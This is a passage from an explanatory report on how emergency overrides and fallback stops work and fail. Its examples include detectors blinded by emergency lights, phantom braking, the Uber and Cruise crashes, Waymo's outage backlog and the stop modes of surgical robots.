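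One-of-three voting suits a protective override when a false stop does little harm, and three-of-three suits an exception that would be dangerous to use by mistake. Two-of-three voting keeps working if one sensor gets stuck on either answer. In all three cases, a designer who wants to cut the error rate further should first look for what the sensors have in common. Three cameras facing the same low sun are likely to fail together. A camera and a radar differ much more, but they may still send their data to the same program, where a single fault could affect both.

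### Emergency lights that hide the vehicle

A shared cause is especially harmful if it tends to be present in emergencies. Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) found in *PaniCar* that an emergency vehicle's flashing lights can make the vehicle harder for software to detect. They used the front camera of a Tesla Model 3 to take a 30-second video of a Honda Civic fitted with red and blue flashing lights, which were off for the first half and on for the second. They then ran four widely used object-detection programs on each frame.

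The programs detected the car with a steady confidence above 0.9 when the lights were off. When the lights were on, the score fluctuated, and in at least three of the programs it sometimes fell below 0.4. In one pair of images, it was 0.98 without the lights and 0.03 with them. The glare changes the pattern of light and dark in the image of the car, and the effect is strongest in the dark. A car that ignores detections below a fixed score could therefore stop detecting a parked fire engine several times in a few seconds.

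Feldman and colleagues found similar behavior with footage from other driver-assistance cameras. Adding a tracker, a program that follows an object from one image to the next, did not solve the problem. Existing methods for removing glare did not solve it either. They made the images look better but did little to improve detection, and they were too slow for driving.

The study began with 16 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles, but it cannot explain them because Feldman and colleagues had no access to Tesla's detection software. They also note that driver distraction had already been identified as a primary cause. They sent their findings to the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which replied that it knew of driver-assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to flashing emergency lights.

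Their remedy keeps the original detector and adds a second one, trained on images of emergency vehicles. Another program removes the glare from the picture before the second detector receives it, and a final step combines the two sets of detections. For two of the detection programs, this raised the average confidence by 0.20 and its lower bound by 0.33, while processing 30 to 50 images a second. This resembles a one-of-two vote, so it should reduce missed vehicles but might add false detections. Radar would be a more independent check because visible light does not affect it. The problem is also a security concern, since an attacker could flash such lights on purpose.

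### What a clean test record proves

After n tests without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. If each test fails with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, so a failure rate above 3/n would have produced at least one failure with a probability of more than 95%.

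This gives the upper limit of about 10% mentioned earlier for the walking robot that missed no stops in 30 trials. To show that an override misses fewer than 1% of emergencies, a developer needs about 300 staged emergencies without a miss. To show that it makes fewer than one false stop in 10,000 hours, the developer needs 30,000 hours without a false stop. Ten cars driving ten hours a day would take about 300 days to reach that total. A single false stop in that time raises the required total to about 47,000 hours. Hours driven before a change to the detection software may no longer count.

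The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and take place in conditions like those the machine will work in. Eighty-three hours of driving contain about three million checks, but if all the driving is on one sunny highway, the checks are far from independent and cover only a narrow range of conditions.

Vacalebri-Lloret, Banchero and colleagues (2026), in *A 360° Multi-camera System for Blue Emergency Light Detection*, trained a program to recognize the flashing blue lights of European ambulances, fire engines and police cars. On 455 test images, it was 94.7% accurate and found 94.1% of the lights, missing about one in 17. It would miss fewer vehicles than lights, because finding one light is enough to detect the vehicle.

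But the images come from videos of emergency vehicles with their lights on, and a car spends nearly all its time on streets with no emergency vehicle. The test therefore gives little evidence of how often shop signs, reflections or blue advertising screens would trigger the detector in a day of ordinary driving. Because of the base-rate problem, that false-alarm rate would largely determine whether anyone could use the detector to make a car pull over.

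### Braking for nothing

Automatic emergency braking (AEB), probably the most familiar override on the road, applies the brakes when its sensors detect an imminent collision. According to NHTSA, almost all new light vehicles in the United States have it, and it prevents many crashes. Drivers call its false activations phantom braking, and NHTSA has investigated several manufacturers over them.

In January 2025, NHTSA upgraded its investigation of an automatic braking problem in 295,125 Honda Insight and Passport vehicles to an engineering analysis, in which its engineers examine the vehicles. TFLcar's *NHTSA Intensifies Investigation Into Honda Insight, Passport Over Automatic Braking System Problem* (2025) reports that the agency had reviewed 475 cases, including three crashes, two with alleged injuries. Honda replied that some customers may not have understood the system's limitations.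 Its dealers could not reproduce the fault and had told customers the braking was normal.

Another investigation covered about three million Honda CR-Vs and Accords. Daily Hornet's *93 Injuries Linked to Honda CR-V and Accord Phantom Braking* reports 2,876 complaints, 47 crashes, 93 people injured and no deaths.

False activations may be more dangerous in heavy trucks, which other drivers may not expect to stop suddenly. NHTSA opened an investigation of Freightliner and Western Star trucks in 2023, and it was still active in November 2026. Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* mentions hundreds of reports, including 24 of crashes, 13 of alleged injuries and one of a death. Land Line is the magazine of a truck drivers' association that has campaigned against making AEB mandatory in trucks, so its choice of stories is not neutral. One driver it interviewed,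 Carrie Moore, was on a snowy Michigan highway when a false activation made her truck jackknife and nearly hit the median, according to *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates*.

The recall in the first of these articles shows how a working sensor can cause a false activation. In November 2026, the manufacturer Paccar recalled more than 6,000 Peterbilt and Kenworth trucks because their software did not save the radar settings correctly and went back to a default for a radar mounted farther to the left. The truck could then treat a slow or stationary vehicle in the left lane as if it were straight ahead. Paccar estimated that 0.1% of the trucks had the defect, and it knew of eight reports and no injuries. A second radar with the same wrong setting would have placed the vehicle in the same wrong position.

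In 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into unexpected braking in about 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars. It closed the investigation without a recall on July 2, 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). The agency had about 300 complaints when the investigation opened. After Tesla changed its software in early 2022, reported incidents eventually fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026, according to Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026).

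However, *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026) points out that these incidents occurred while Autopilot, Full Self-Driving or adaptive cruise control was controlling the car, and did not involve automatic emergency braking. The cars typically slowed by 10 to 20 mph on a highway with nothing in front of them, but stayed in their lanes and did not stop. Complaints had risen after Tesla switched from combined radar and cameras to cameras alone in 2021, as one would expect if the radar had been correcting some of the cameras' mistakes. But they also rose after Tesla announced a recall for phantom braking that year, so publicity may explain part of the increase.

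Complaints are a poor measure of how often overrides fail. Nobody knows how many false activations go unreported, and the counts don't include the hours driven or the crashes the systems prevented. Complaints are even less useful for measuring missed activations. A driver notices when the car brakes for no reason, but if AEB fails to react to a stopped car, the driver usually brakes and never learns that the system missed it. Missed activations tend to be discovered only after a crash or when someone else records them, as happened with driverless taxis that passed stopped school buses.

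### The American standard for emergency braking

Since complaints reveal so little, regulators also test the systems directly. NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 in May 2024 to make AEB compulsory in new cars and light trucks and set minimum requirements for it. The current text, in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, limits both false and missed activations.

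The tests for missed activations cover cars ahead that are stopped, moving more slowly or braking, and pedestrians who are crossing the road, standing in it or walking along it. Some of the pedestrian tests take place in the dark. The car must avoid contact in every test. When approaching a stopped car, it must do this at up to 80 km/h without the driver's help and at up to 100 km/h with the driver braking moderately.

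Two tests check for false activation, both at 80 km/h in daylight. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind used to cover holes during roadworks. The plate reflects radar strongly. In the other, the car drives between two parked cars 4.5 m apart. The system fails if it adds 0.25 g or more (about 2.5 m/s²) to the deceleration that the driver's own braking would produce, so a car can brake slightly for the steel plate and still pass.

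These two tests leave out many of the situations that cause false activations. Truck drivers have told the government that guardrails on a curve and the shadow of an overpass triggered false braking, according to Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected*. The standard does not cover heavy trucks, but similar scenes could confuse a car, and the test track has none of them. The track is straight and dry, with no overhead structures and nothing but the test objects within 7.4 m on either side. The test car does not drive toward a low sun. Repeating the tests would not help much, because ten runs over the plate without false braking would show only that the car brakes for it less than about 26% of the time (for so few trials, the exact limit is somewhat lower than 3/n).

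The two sets of tests also conflict. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 8 m to stop from 40 km/h and 31 m from 80 km/h, so it must decide to brake 0.7 s before the collision at the lower speed and 1.4 s before it at the higher one. At the higher speed, the obstacle is then four times as far away, and an attentive driver may still be about to steer around it. Cars required to avoid collisions at higher speeds must therefore act on weaker evidence, unless their sensors improve.

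Carmakers base their case against the standard mainly on this trade-off. Their US association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, argues that the rule would lead to more rear-end collisions, Automotive Fleet reports. The association's president, John Bozzella, said that without substantial changes the standard would make driving "unpredictable and erratic", according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, the French version of a Reuters report. Physics suggests that rear-end collisions would increase, but the size of the effect has to be measured, and the industry has a financial interest in a weaker rule.

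NHTSA, however, estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year. It estimated the cost at $354 million a year, according to the same Reuters report.

The standard is still law, but its future is uncertain. The Alliance challenged it in a federal appeals court in January 2025, and the court paused the case the next month while the government reviewed the rule, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the compliance deadline for large manufacturers from September 1, 2029, to September 1, 2031. The 2029 deadline applies until the agency adopts the change, although the title of its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, suggests the extension is final.

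NHTSA gave missed activation as its reason for the extension. In preliminary tests, 2025 model-year cars could not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light. The agency also asked for data on false braking and its risks, so it may change more than the date. Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the extension "an unnecessary delay" that endangers road users.

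### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a human operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, describes an override whose designers had tried hard to avoid false alarms.

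The car's sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, which was early enough to stop. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software predicted her path without using her earlier positions, so it repeatedly failed to recognize that she was walking into the car's lane. It also did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

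Uber's software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact but did not brake. The company's engineers had been concerned that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently, so they had built in a one-second delay, which they called action suppression. During the delay, the software could check the hazard and look for another path, and the operator could take over. At about 43 mph, the car traveled about 19 m in that second.

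When the second was over, even the hardest braking the system allowed could no longer prevent the collision. In such cases, the system was designed only to sound a warning and slow the car gradually. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Immediate braking would not have prevented the collision either. At the system's limit of 7 m/s², the car needed about 27 m to stop and had about 22 m. If it had braked at that rate as soon as it recognized the danger, it would have hit her at roughly 18 mph, or somewhat faster because brakes take time to reach full force. Pedestrians are much more likely to survive a collision at that speed. The delay probably made the crash worse, but the car had already lost more than four seconds because it classified her inconsistently.

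Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had fitted it with an emergency braking system, which Uber disabled whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product, but the results suggest that Uber removed an independent check that would have been useful.

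The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone. It also blamed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and poor supervision of operators. Uber relied on her to act during the one-second delay, when the software did not, although people who supervise a mostly reliable machine tend to stop paying attention. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and kept Volvo's system switched on.

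### When waiting saves lives

Waiting before an override can also be the right choice, and the best evidence for this comes from medicine. An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator monitors the heart and, if it detects a dangerously fast rhythm in the lower chambers, tries to restore a normal one with rapid pacing pulses or an electric shock. It is triggered largely by a fast heart rate that lasts for a certain time. But exercise or a less dangerous disturbance in the upper chambers can also make the heart beat fast, and the device may then treat the patient unnecessarily. Shocks are painful, and unnecessary treatment may harm the heart.

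In the 2012 paper *Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality through ICD Programming*, Arthur Moss and colleagues reported MADIT-RIT, a randomized trial of stricter triggers for implanted defibrillators (ICDs). They assigned 1,500 patients to one of three settings and followed them for an average of 1.4 years. The conventional setting treated heart rates of 170 to 199 beats per minute after 2.5 seconds, and rates of 200 or more after one second. The high-rate setting treated only rates of 200 or more, after 2.5 seconds. The delayed setting treated rates of 170 to 199 after 60 seconds, 200 to 249 after 12 seconds, and 250 or more after 2.5 seconds.

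| Setting | Patients with inappropriate treatment | Patients with appropriate treatment | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 20% | 22% | 6.6% |
| High-rate | 4% | 9% | 3.2% |
| Delayed | 5% | 6% | 4.3% |

Both stricter settings cut the risk of a first inappropriate treatment by more than three-quarters. The risk of death was 55% lower with the high-rate setting than with the conventional one, which was statistically significant. It was 44% lower with the delayed setting, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.06). Missed dangerous rhythms would be expected to cause more fainting, but fainting did not increase significantly.

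Devices with the conventional setting also treated many more patients appropriately, for rhythms that really did come from the lower chambers of the heart, yet more patients with that setting died. Many of these rhythms probably stop by themselves if the device waits. An activation can therefore be correct, because the condition is present, and still be unnecessary.

The result on deaths is less certain than the result on inappropriate treatment, because only 71 patients died in the trial. Boston Scientific, which makes the devices, paid for the study. The patients had never had a dangerous rhythm of this kind before, so real emergencies were relatively rare among them. Emergencies are more common in patients who have already survived one, and a long delay is riskier for them.

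A defibrillator can wait because a patient can often tolerate a fast rhythm for several seconds, and because the wait shows whether the rhythm will end. The delayed setting also used shorter waits for faster heart rates, down to 2.5 seconds for the fastest and most dangerous rhythms. Uber's delay was one second even when the car had only 1.2 seconds left before impact.

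## When stopping is not safe: driverless cars

When a driverless car detects an emergency, its usual last resort is to stop. The stopped car is then an obstacle, and the remaining danger depends on where it stands, what else is on the road and how soon somebody can move it.

### What counts as a minimal risk condition

The engineering association SAE International defines "minimal risk condition" in J3016, the standard that also defines the levels of driving automation. The definition, quoted in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026), is a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when the car cannot or should not continue its trip. A human user or the automated driving system may bring the car to this condition. The system must do so when a failure affects its driving or when the car leaves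 its operational design domain.

Despite its name, a minimal risk condition under this definition only has to reduce the risk of a crash. The remaining risk doesn't have to be as small as possible, or even acceptable. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that J3016 explicitly excludes safety from its scope. Brettin and colleagues therefore distinguish a minimal risk condition from a safe state, in which the remaining risk is acceptable. A car that has stopped just past a blind bend may be in a minimal risk condition but not a safe state.

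A car can stop in several places, and the better ones demand more of it:

| Where the car stops | What has to work | What risk remains |
|---|---|---|
| In its lane | Brakes, and enough steering to stay straight | Traffic from behind may hit it, and it blocks the lane |
| On the shoulder or at the curb | Also the detection of lane edges, free space, and vehicles and cyclists alongside | Traffic passes close by, and the car may block a ramp or a bike lane |
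| In a parking lot, depot or other safe place | Nearly everything, perhaps for several minutes | Little, if the car gets there |

The safest place to stop is the hardest to reach for a car that has just had a failure. J3016 gives stopping in the lane as an example of "failure mitigation", which it distinguishes from reaching a minimal risk condition.

*Automated vehicles* (2026), which examines what can happen after such stops, puts the risk of standing even on a hard shoulder slightly above the accepted threshold. A remote operator can leave the car there for a while before deciding what to do. If the car has stopped somewhere worse, the operator may have to choose between leaving it and moving it when both carry an unacceptable risk.

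### Three assumptions behind the stop

The argument that stopping minimizes risk has three premises: a stopped car hits nobody, other traffic can get past it, and help will come. In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) say today's fallbacks are based on the idea that less motion means less risk. They object that this works only if other road users can adapt to a stationary car.

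Other vehicles can hit a car that stops in traffic, especially while it is still braking. Suppose a robotaxi is driving at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h) with another car 14 m behind it, whose driver takes 1.5 s to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the robotaxi brakes at 8 m/s², the driver needs a gap of about 25 m to avoid hitting it, but if it brakes at 3 m/s², about 7 m is enough. A fallback that always brakes as hard as possible can therefore cause a crash that a gentler stop would avoid.

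Some of Brettin's group had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on a city street and brakes in a straight line. They varied the reaction times and braking rates of the cars behind it, and concluded that this fallback was unsafe under their assumptions. According to British guidance on remote driving, which they cite, a straight-line stop is unlikely to be low-risk in many situations.

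Whether other traffic can get past depends on the street and on how many cars have stopped. Tandon and colleagues list a 2024 incident in which several driverless cars pulled over as intended during a storm in Austin, Texas, but partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. In August 2023, about ten robotaxis operated by Cruise stopped at the same time in San Francisco's North Beach and blocked its narrow streets. That incident may have influenced the design of the cars' fallback, which caused a much more serious accident two months later.

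### Cruise, October 2023

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal, and the impact threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. Cruise (2024) later released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent reconstructed what happened after the robotaxi hit her:

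| Time after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The car's front bumper hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | The car starts moving again in order to pull over |
| 3.8 s | Traction control intervenes because her body is resisting the car's motion |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch between the wheels' rotation triggers another stop |
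| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest, about 20 feet beyond its first stop |

During the second movement, the car dragged her under it at up to 7.7 mph.

The software detected the collision and triggered the override, but it chose the wrong response. It classified the collision as a side impact, for which the response was to stop in the outermost lane. If it had identified a frontal collision with a person, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors had only the pedestrian's raised leg in view, so the software had the wrong position for her.

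Even the milder response should have left the car where it was, because it was already in the outermost lane. But the edge of that lane was mislabeled on the car's map, so the software treated the position as unsuitable and drove the car on to find another. Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed. The override failed because it relied on wrong information about the side of the impact and the edge of the lane.

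The car never detected that a person was underneath, although a side camera had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time. The mismatch between the wheels triggered the final stop, under a rule meant for cars that can no longer move properly. Without that rule, Koopman notes, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

According to the Exponent analysis for Cruise, an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without investigating. Koopman similarly proposes that, before moving after a collision, a driverless car should locate every pedestrian and cyclist, including anyone who might be underneath it, and briefly wait for remote staff. Cruise's staff connected to the car within five seconds, but by then it was already pulling over.

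The formula for weighing the harms of false and missed activations supports waiting. If dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a minute, the car should stay where it is whenever the chance that someone is underneath exceeds about 0.01%. The chance was clearly higher than 0.01%, because Cruise's software already treated any object that was not a vehicle as a possible pedestrian.

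Most of the avoidable harm in the crash came after the car left its first stop, which lasted a twentieth of a second. The premise that a stopped car strikes nobody held during that stop. Exponent's timeline therefore contradicts Tandon and colleagues, who present the crash as a case in which a sudden stop caused more harm.

Koopman suspects that public criticism of stranded robotaxis, including those in North Beach, encouraged Cruise to design its cars to clear the lane so quickly. He has no direct evidence, but the incentive is plausible, because a company that hears complaints only about blocked streets will tend to make its cars move sooner.

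California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, accusing the company of not telling regulators about the dragging. Cruise then recalled 950 vehicles.

### San Francisco without traffic lights, December 2025

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened traffic lights across the city. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the cars sometimes sent a request for a remote worker to confirm their choice before they moved. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its service, and they had worked in smaller outages. During this outage, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars stood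 in the road waiting for a response.

This can happen even if every car works as designed. A few people can normally assist many cars because the cars need help at different times. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo has 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles. A power cut makes hundreds of cars need help at once, just as fog can blind three sensors at the same time.

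A hypothetical example shows how quickly requests can overwhelm the operators. Suppose 800 cars share 20 operators, and each request takes half a minute, so the operators can answer 40 a minute. On a normal day, each car sends one request every two hours. That makes about seven requests a minute, and hardly any car has to wait.

During a power cut, each car might need an answer after every five minutes of driving. If every answer were immediate, the 800 cars would send 160 requests a minute, but the operators can answer only 40. Each car therefore gets an answer every 20 minutes on average. It drives for five of those minutes and waits for the other 15, so about 600 of the 800 cars are standing still at any moment. Doubling the number of operators would still leave half the cars standing. If the cars asked a quarter as often, the operators could roughly keep up.

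Delays can cause further delays, because a waiting car may block others that then need help too. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, noticed in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others. Operators would then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately. Smith also speculated that the cars might have lost their wireless connection or rejected the operators' suggestions. In its explanation, Waymo cited the backlog but did not say how it sorted the requests.

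The sources disagree on whether to count stoppages or cars. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. KQED and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, report more than 1,500 stalled cars. Stoppages are probably the right unit, because 1,500 different cars would be about half of Waymo's national fleet.

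It is also unclear how long the cars were stopped. Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors at a hearing in March 2026. Adam Wood, who is retired from the San Francisco Fire Department, told a state Senate committee that month that dozens of cars had been stuck at intersections for 20 minutes to almost an hour. His figure may be unreliable because it comes from an AI-generated summary of the committee hearing, Citizen Portal's *First responders say robotaxis can block emergency access* (2026).

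Other traffic could not always get past. Fortune (2025) reports that one resident found five Waymos crowding the intersection outside his apartment, and that his Uber driver had to swerve through them to pick him up. At least three of the cars hindered emergency crews.

Help was also slow to arrive. KQED reported that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders. The city's dispatchers called the hotline 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo counted 62 cars that its roadside staff or tow trucks had to retrieve, and first responders moved two more. A 2024 state law gave companies until July 2026 to provide a hotline that connects first responders to a human operator within 30 seconds.

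During the outage, Waymo suspended its service, had its cars pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. According to Wang, the company can now alert the whole fleet to a regional outage, so that cars at dark intersections don't have to send requests for help.

This is probably a better remedy than adding staff, because it removes the requests that caused the backlog. But it lifts a safety check, so Waymo needs good evidence of an outage before it sends the message. It also works only for emergencies the company has anticipated. After an earthquake, cars might need help with damaged roads, and the message might not reach them if cell towers were down.

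The failure was foreseeable, though not its scale. Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley had already called for emergency planning that accounted for lost communications and overwhelmed remote assistants, and a federal advisory committee had recommended similar planning in late 2024.

### Better cooperation with people

Tandon and colleagues collected 11 publicly reported incidents and sorted them by which part of the driving system fell short: perception (detecting and interpreting the surroundings), planning (choosing what to do) or control (carrying it out). They put seven incidents under control, six under planning and five under perception, with several in more than one category.

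For example, the paper attributes the failures in the Austin storm to planning, because the cars chose bad places to stop. It attributes another incident, in which a car drove through an emergency scene and into downed wires, to perception. The incidents come from news reports, hearings and official documents, so the counts do not show how common each type of failure is. One of the 11 incidents involved a food delivery robot rather than a car.

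They mainly conclude that cars need to cooperate better with people by recognizing who has authority on the road, interpreting gestures and spoken instructions, and accepting guidance from remote operators when their own rules are not enough. In December, when police officers were directing traffic at dark intersections, a car that could interpret an officer's wave would not have needed to contact a remote operator. But more remote guidance would have made the queue longer unless Waymo had also added staff.

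### Where a remote operator may drive

Teleoperation covers both remote assistance, in which a person advises the car while its software drives, and remote driving, in which the person steers and brakes. Companies can use it to get a car through places that its software cannot handle. Brettin and colleagues point out a problem that could arise if a remote operator is driving a car through a construction site outside its operational design domain. If the connection fails halfway, the operator can't control the car, and its software isn't designed for the place it is in. The car might hit a worker, or brake so hard that the vehicle behind hits it.

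A second network connection makes this less likely but cannot rule it out, because the car's manufacturer does not control the cell towers or how busy they are. Brettin and colleagues therefore propose basing the limits of teleoperation on the car's fallback rather than on network quality. A remote operator could take the car only to places where an on-board system built solely to stop it could still bring it to an adequate stop without help. This applies the idea of the recoverable set to teleoperation.

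The proposal differs from the international standard ISO 23793-1, which assigns the stopping maneuver to the automated driving system rather than a separate one. If the same software drives and stops the car, a situation that makes the driving fail may also make the stopping fail. But it is hard to build a separate system that can find a good place to stop in a construction site. Brettin and colleagues illustrate their concept with an example but do not test it on a car. If the separate system were no more capable than the main one, the rule would forbid teleoperation in many of the places where companies most want to use it.

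The rule covers lost connections, whereas the cars in December were waiting for someone to answer their requests. The same principle could still apply. A car that may need an answer could send its request before it enters the intersection, and wait where other vehicles can pass. The wait would then do much less harm, even if the queue of requests were long.

### A floor under the concept

Smith wants to change the definition itself. For four years, he has argued that J3016 should add a floor to the minimal risk condition, that is, a minimum standard that a stop must meet to count as one. (He adds that the term may soon change to "mitigated risk condition", which would at least promise less.)

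Smith's argument affects how companies may describe their cars. Under J3016, a level 3 system may rely on a human to take over when it cannot continue, while a level 4 system has to manage the fallback by itself. In his view, a Waymo's level depends on what it does while it waits for remote assistance. It belongs in level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition, but arguably in level 3 if it simply pauses in an active lane "in a way that a human driver would not".

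A floor would make it harder to count any motionless car as a success. But if it ruled out all stopping in an active lane, it could encourage the behavior that injured the pedestrian in 2023, when the Cruise car left a good stopping place to look for a better one. Smith's comparison with a human driver avoids this problem, because a competent driver doesn't wait many minutes at a dark traffic light but does stay in the lane after hitting someone. However, engineers can't test "what a human driver would do" as easily as whether a car has left the lane.

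### The case for the plain stop

All of these proposals require more of the car, or of the people who support it, than a plain stop in the lane does. For a plain stop, the car needs brakes and enough steering to stay straight, but no map, view of the curb or free space beside the road. Engineers can therefore test a plain stop thoroughly, while a pull-over has to work among cyclists, parked cars and errors in the map. In the Cruise crash, the pull-over depended on two pieces of wrong information that a plain stop would not have needed.

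Tandon and colleagues accept this argument when a car has a mechanical failure or bad weather has degraded its sensors. They think such a car should stop as soon as possible and wait. A plain stop is also the best choice right after a collision, because any further movement would rely on a picture of the surroundings that may be wrong. The argument for stopping is weaker on a fast highway, where the vehicles behind need much longer to stop. Braking gently helps, but the stopped car is still an obstacle in the lane.

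The argument is weakest when the car works properly but its software cannot determine how to proceed, as at a dark traffic light. The sensors needed to pull over are still available, so the car gains little from the simplicity of the plain stop. The cause is also likely to affect many cars at once. One car stopped in a lane on a city street holds up the traffic behind it, but several hundred can also block the tow trucks sent to remove them. Developers will miss this problem if they test the stop with one car at a time.

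## Emergency modes in surgical robots

When a surgical robot stops, its instruments are usually still inside the patient. With Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci, the best-known system, a surgeon at a console near the operating table controls several robotic arms, whose instruments enter the body through narrow tubes called cannulas. Each arm may be doing something different when a fault occurs, so the safest way to stop one arm can cause an injury if used on another.

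### Four ways to stop

A robot arm can react to a fault in four basic ways:

- Cut the power. The joint brakes usually need power to stay open, so they close and lock the arm.
- Hold position. The arm stops moving, but its motors stay on and resist any push.
- Go limp. The arm gives way when tissue or a person's hand pushes it.
- Withdraw. The arm pulls the instrument out of the body.

The effect on the patient depends on what the instrument is doing at that moment:

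| | Gripping a bleeding vessel | Needle in tissue that moves with each breath | Idle arm, touching nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cut the power** | The jaws may loosen and let the vessel bleed, or stay shut until someone opens them by hand | The needle stays still while the tissue moves, and may tear it | Little harm, but the arm is in the way |
| **Hold position** | The vessel stays closed as long as the controller works | The needle may tear the tissue | Little harm, unless the controller is faulty |
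| **Go limp** | The grip fails, or the arm sags and pulls on the vessel | The needle moves with the tissue, so it tears less | The arm may sag onto an organ |
| **Withdraw** | The instrument tears the vessel or lets it bleed | A straight needle can leave the way it came, but a curved one may tear the tissue | The arm clears the way if nothing is in its path |

Holding position is the best emergency response for an arm gripping a blood vessel, and going limp is a bad one. The opposite is true for an arm holding a needle. A robot with several arms can face both situations at once.

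The right way to stop also depends on the fault. To hold a position, the controller needs correct readings from the joint sensors. If a faulty sensor's reading jumps by 2 degrees, the controller will move the arm by 2 degrees to correct an error that doesn't exist. An instrument tip 20 cm from that joint would move 7 mm. Locked brakes hold the arm without sensor readings, so the controller should cut the power when the sensors may be wrong, even though the jaws may then loosen.

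A surgical robot usually has better information about its own faults than about the operation. The current in a motor can show that the jaws have closed on something, but not whether it is an artery or a swab. The robot can therefore reasonably freeze all its arms and let people who can see the patient decide what to do next. But a freeze is safe only for a limited time, perhaps an hour if the patient is stable and seconds if the patient is bleeding.

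### What the standard requires

The main safety standard for surgical robots is IEC 80601-2-77 (IEC, 2019). *Safety of Surgical Robots and IEC 80601-2-77* (Chinzei, 2019) calls it the first international standard for these machines. The standard defines a protective stop as one that halts motion to control a risk but leaves the software able to resume the operation. A person or the software can trigger it. The stop can also switch off the energy in the instruments, such as the high-frequency current that cuts or seals tissue, because a motionless instrument could otherwise keep burning the tissue it touches.

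The standard adds two requirements for what it calls essential performance. The robot must not create an unacceptable risk if information essential for the surgery degrades, as when the camera image blurs, or if the robot's control over an instrument's motion degrades. Both requirements specify a result rather than an action, so the manufacturer still has to choose between holding, locking and releasing. An annex provides equations for stopping performance and minimum distances, but only as guidance.

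The standard uses the term "robotically assisted surgical equipment" instead of "robot". Regulators had objected that "robot" implied the machine, not the surgeon, was performing the procedure. The committee agreed that the surgeon keeps some level of control or supervision. IEC (2023) amended the standard to update its references to other medical standards. A draft revision, EVS's *prEN IEC 80601-2-77* (2026), is now open for comment.

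### From a fault to open surgery

When a robot detects a fault that it can't clear by itself, it reports a system error. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) describes two types. The team can reset the system and continue after a recoverable error, but a non-recoverable error ends the robotic part of the operation.

The team then has to free the instruments. If the jaws are still closed on tissue, someone can open them with a hexagonal key from the sterile set, according to *Standardising robotic system setup*. The cart that carries the arms also has a manual drive lever, which is especially important in a power failure. Once the instruments are out, the team undocks the robot by detaching the arms from the cannulas and moving the cart away. The surgeon can then finish with hand-held keyhole instruments or make a large incision and convert to open surgery.

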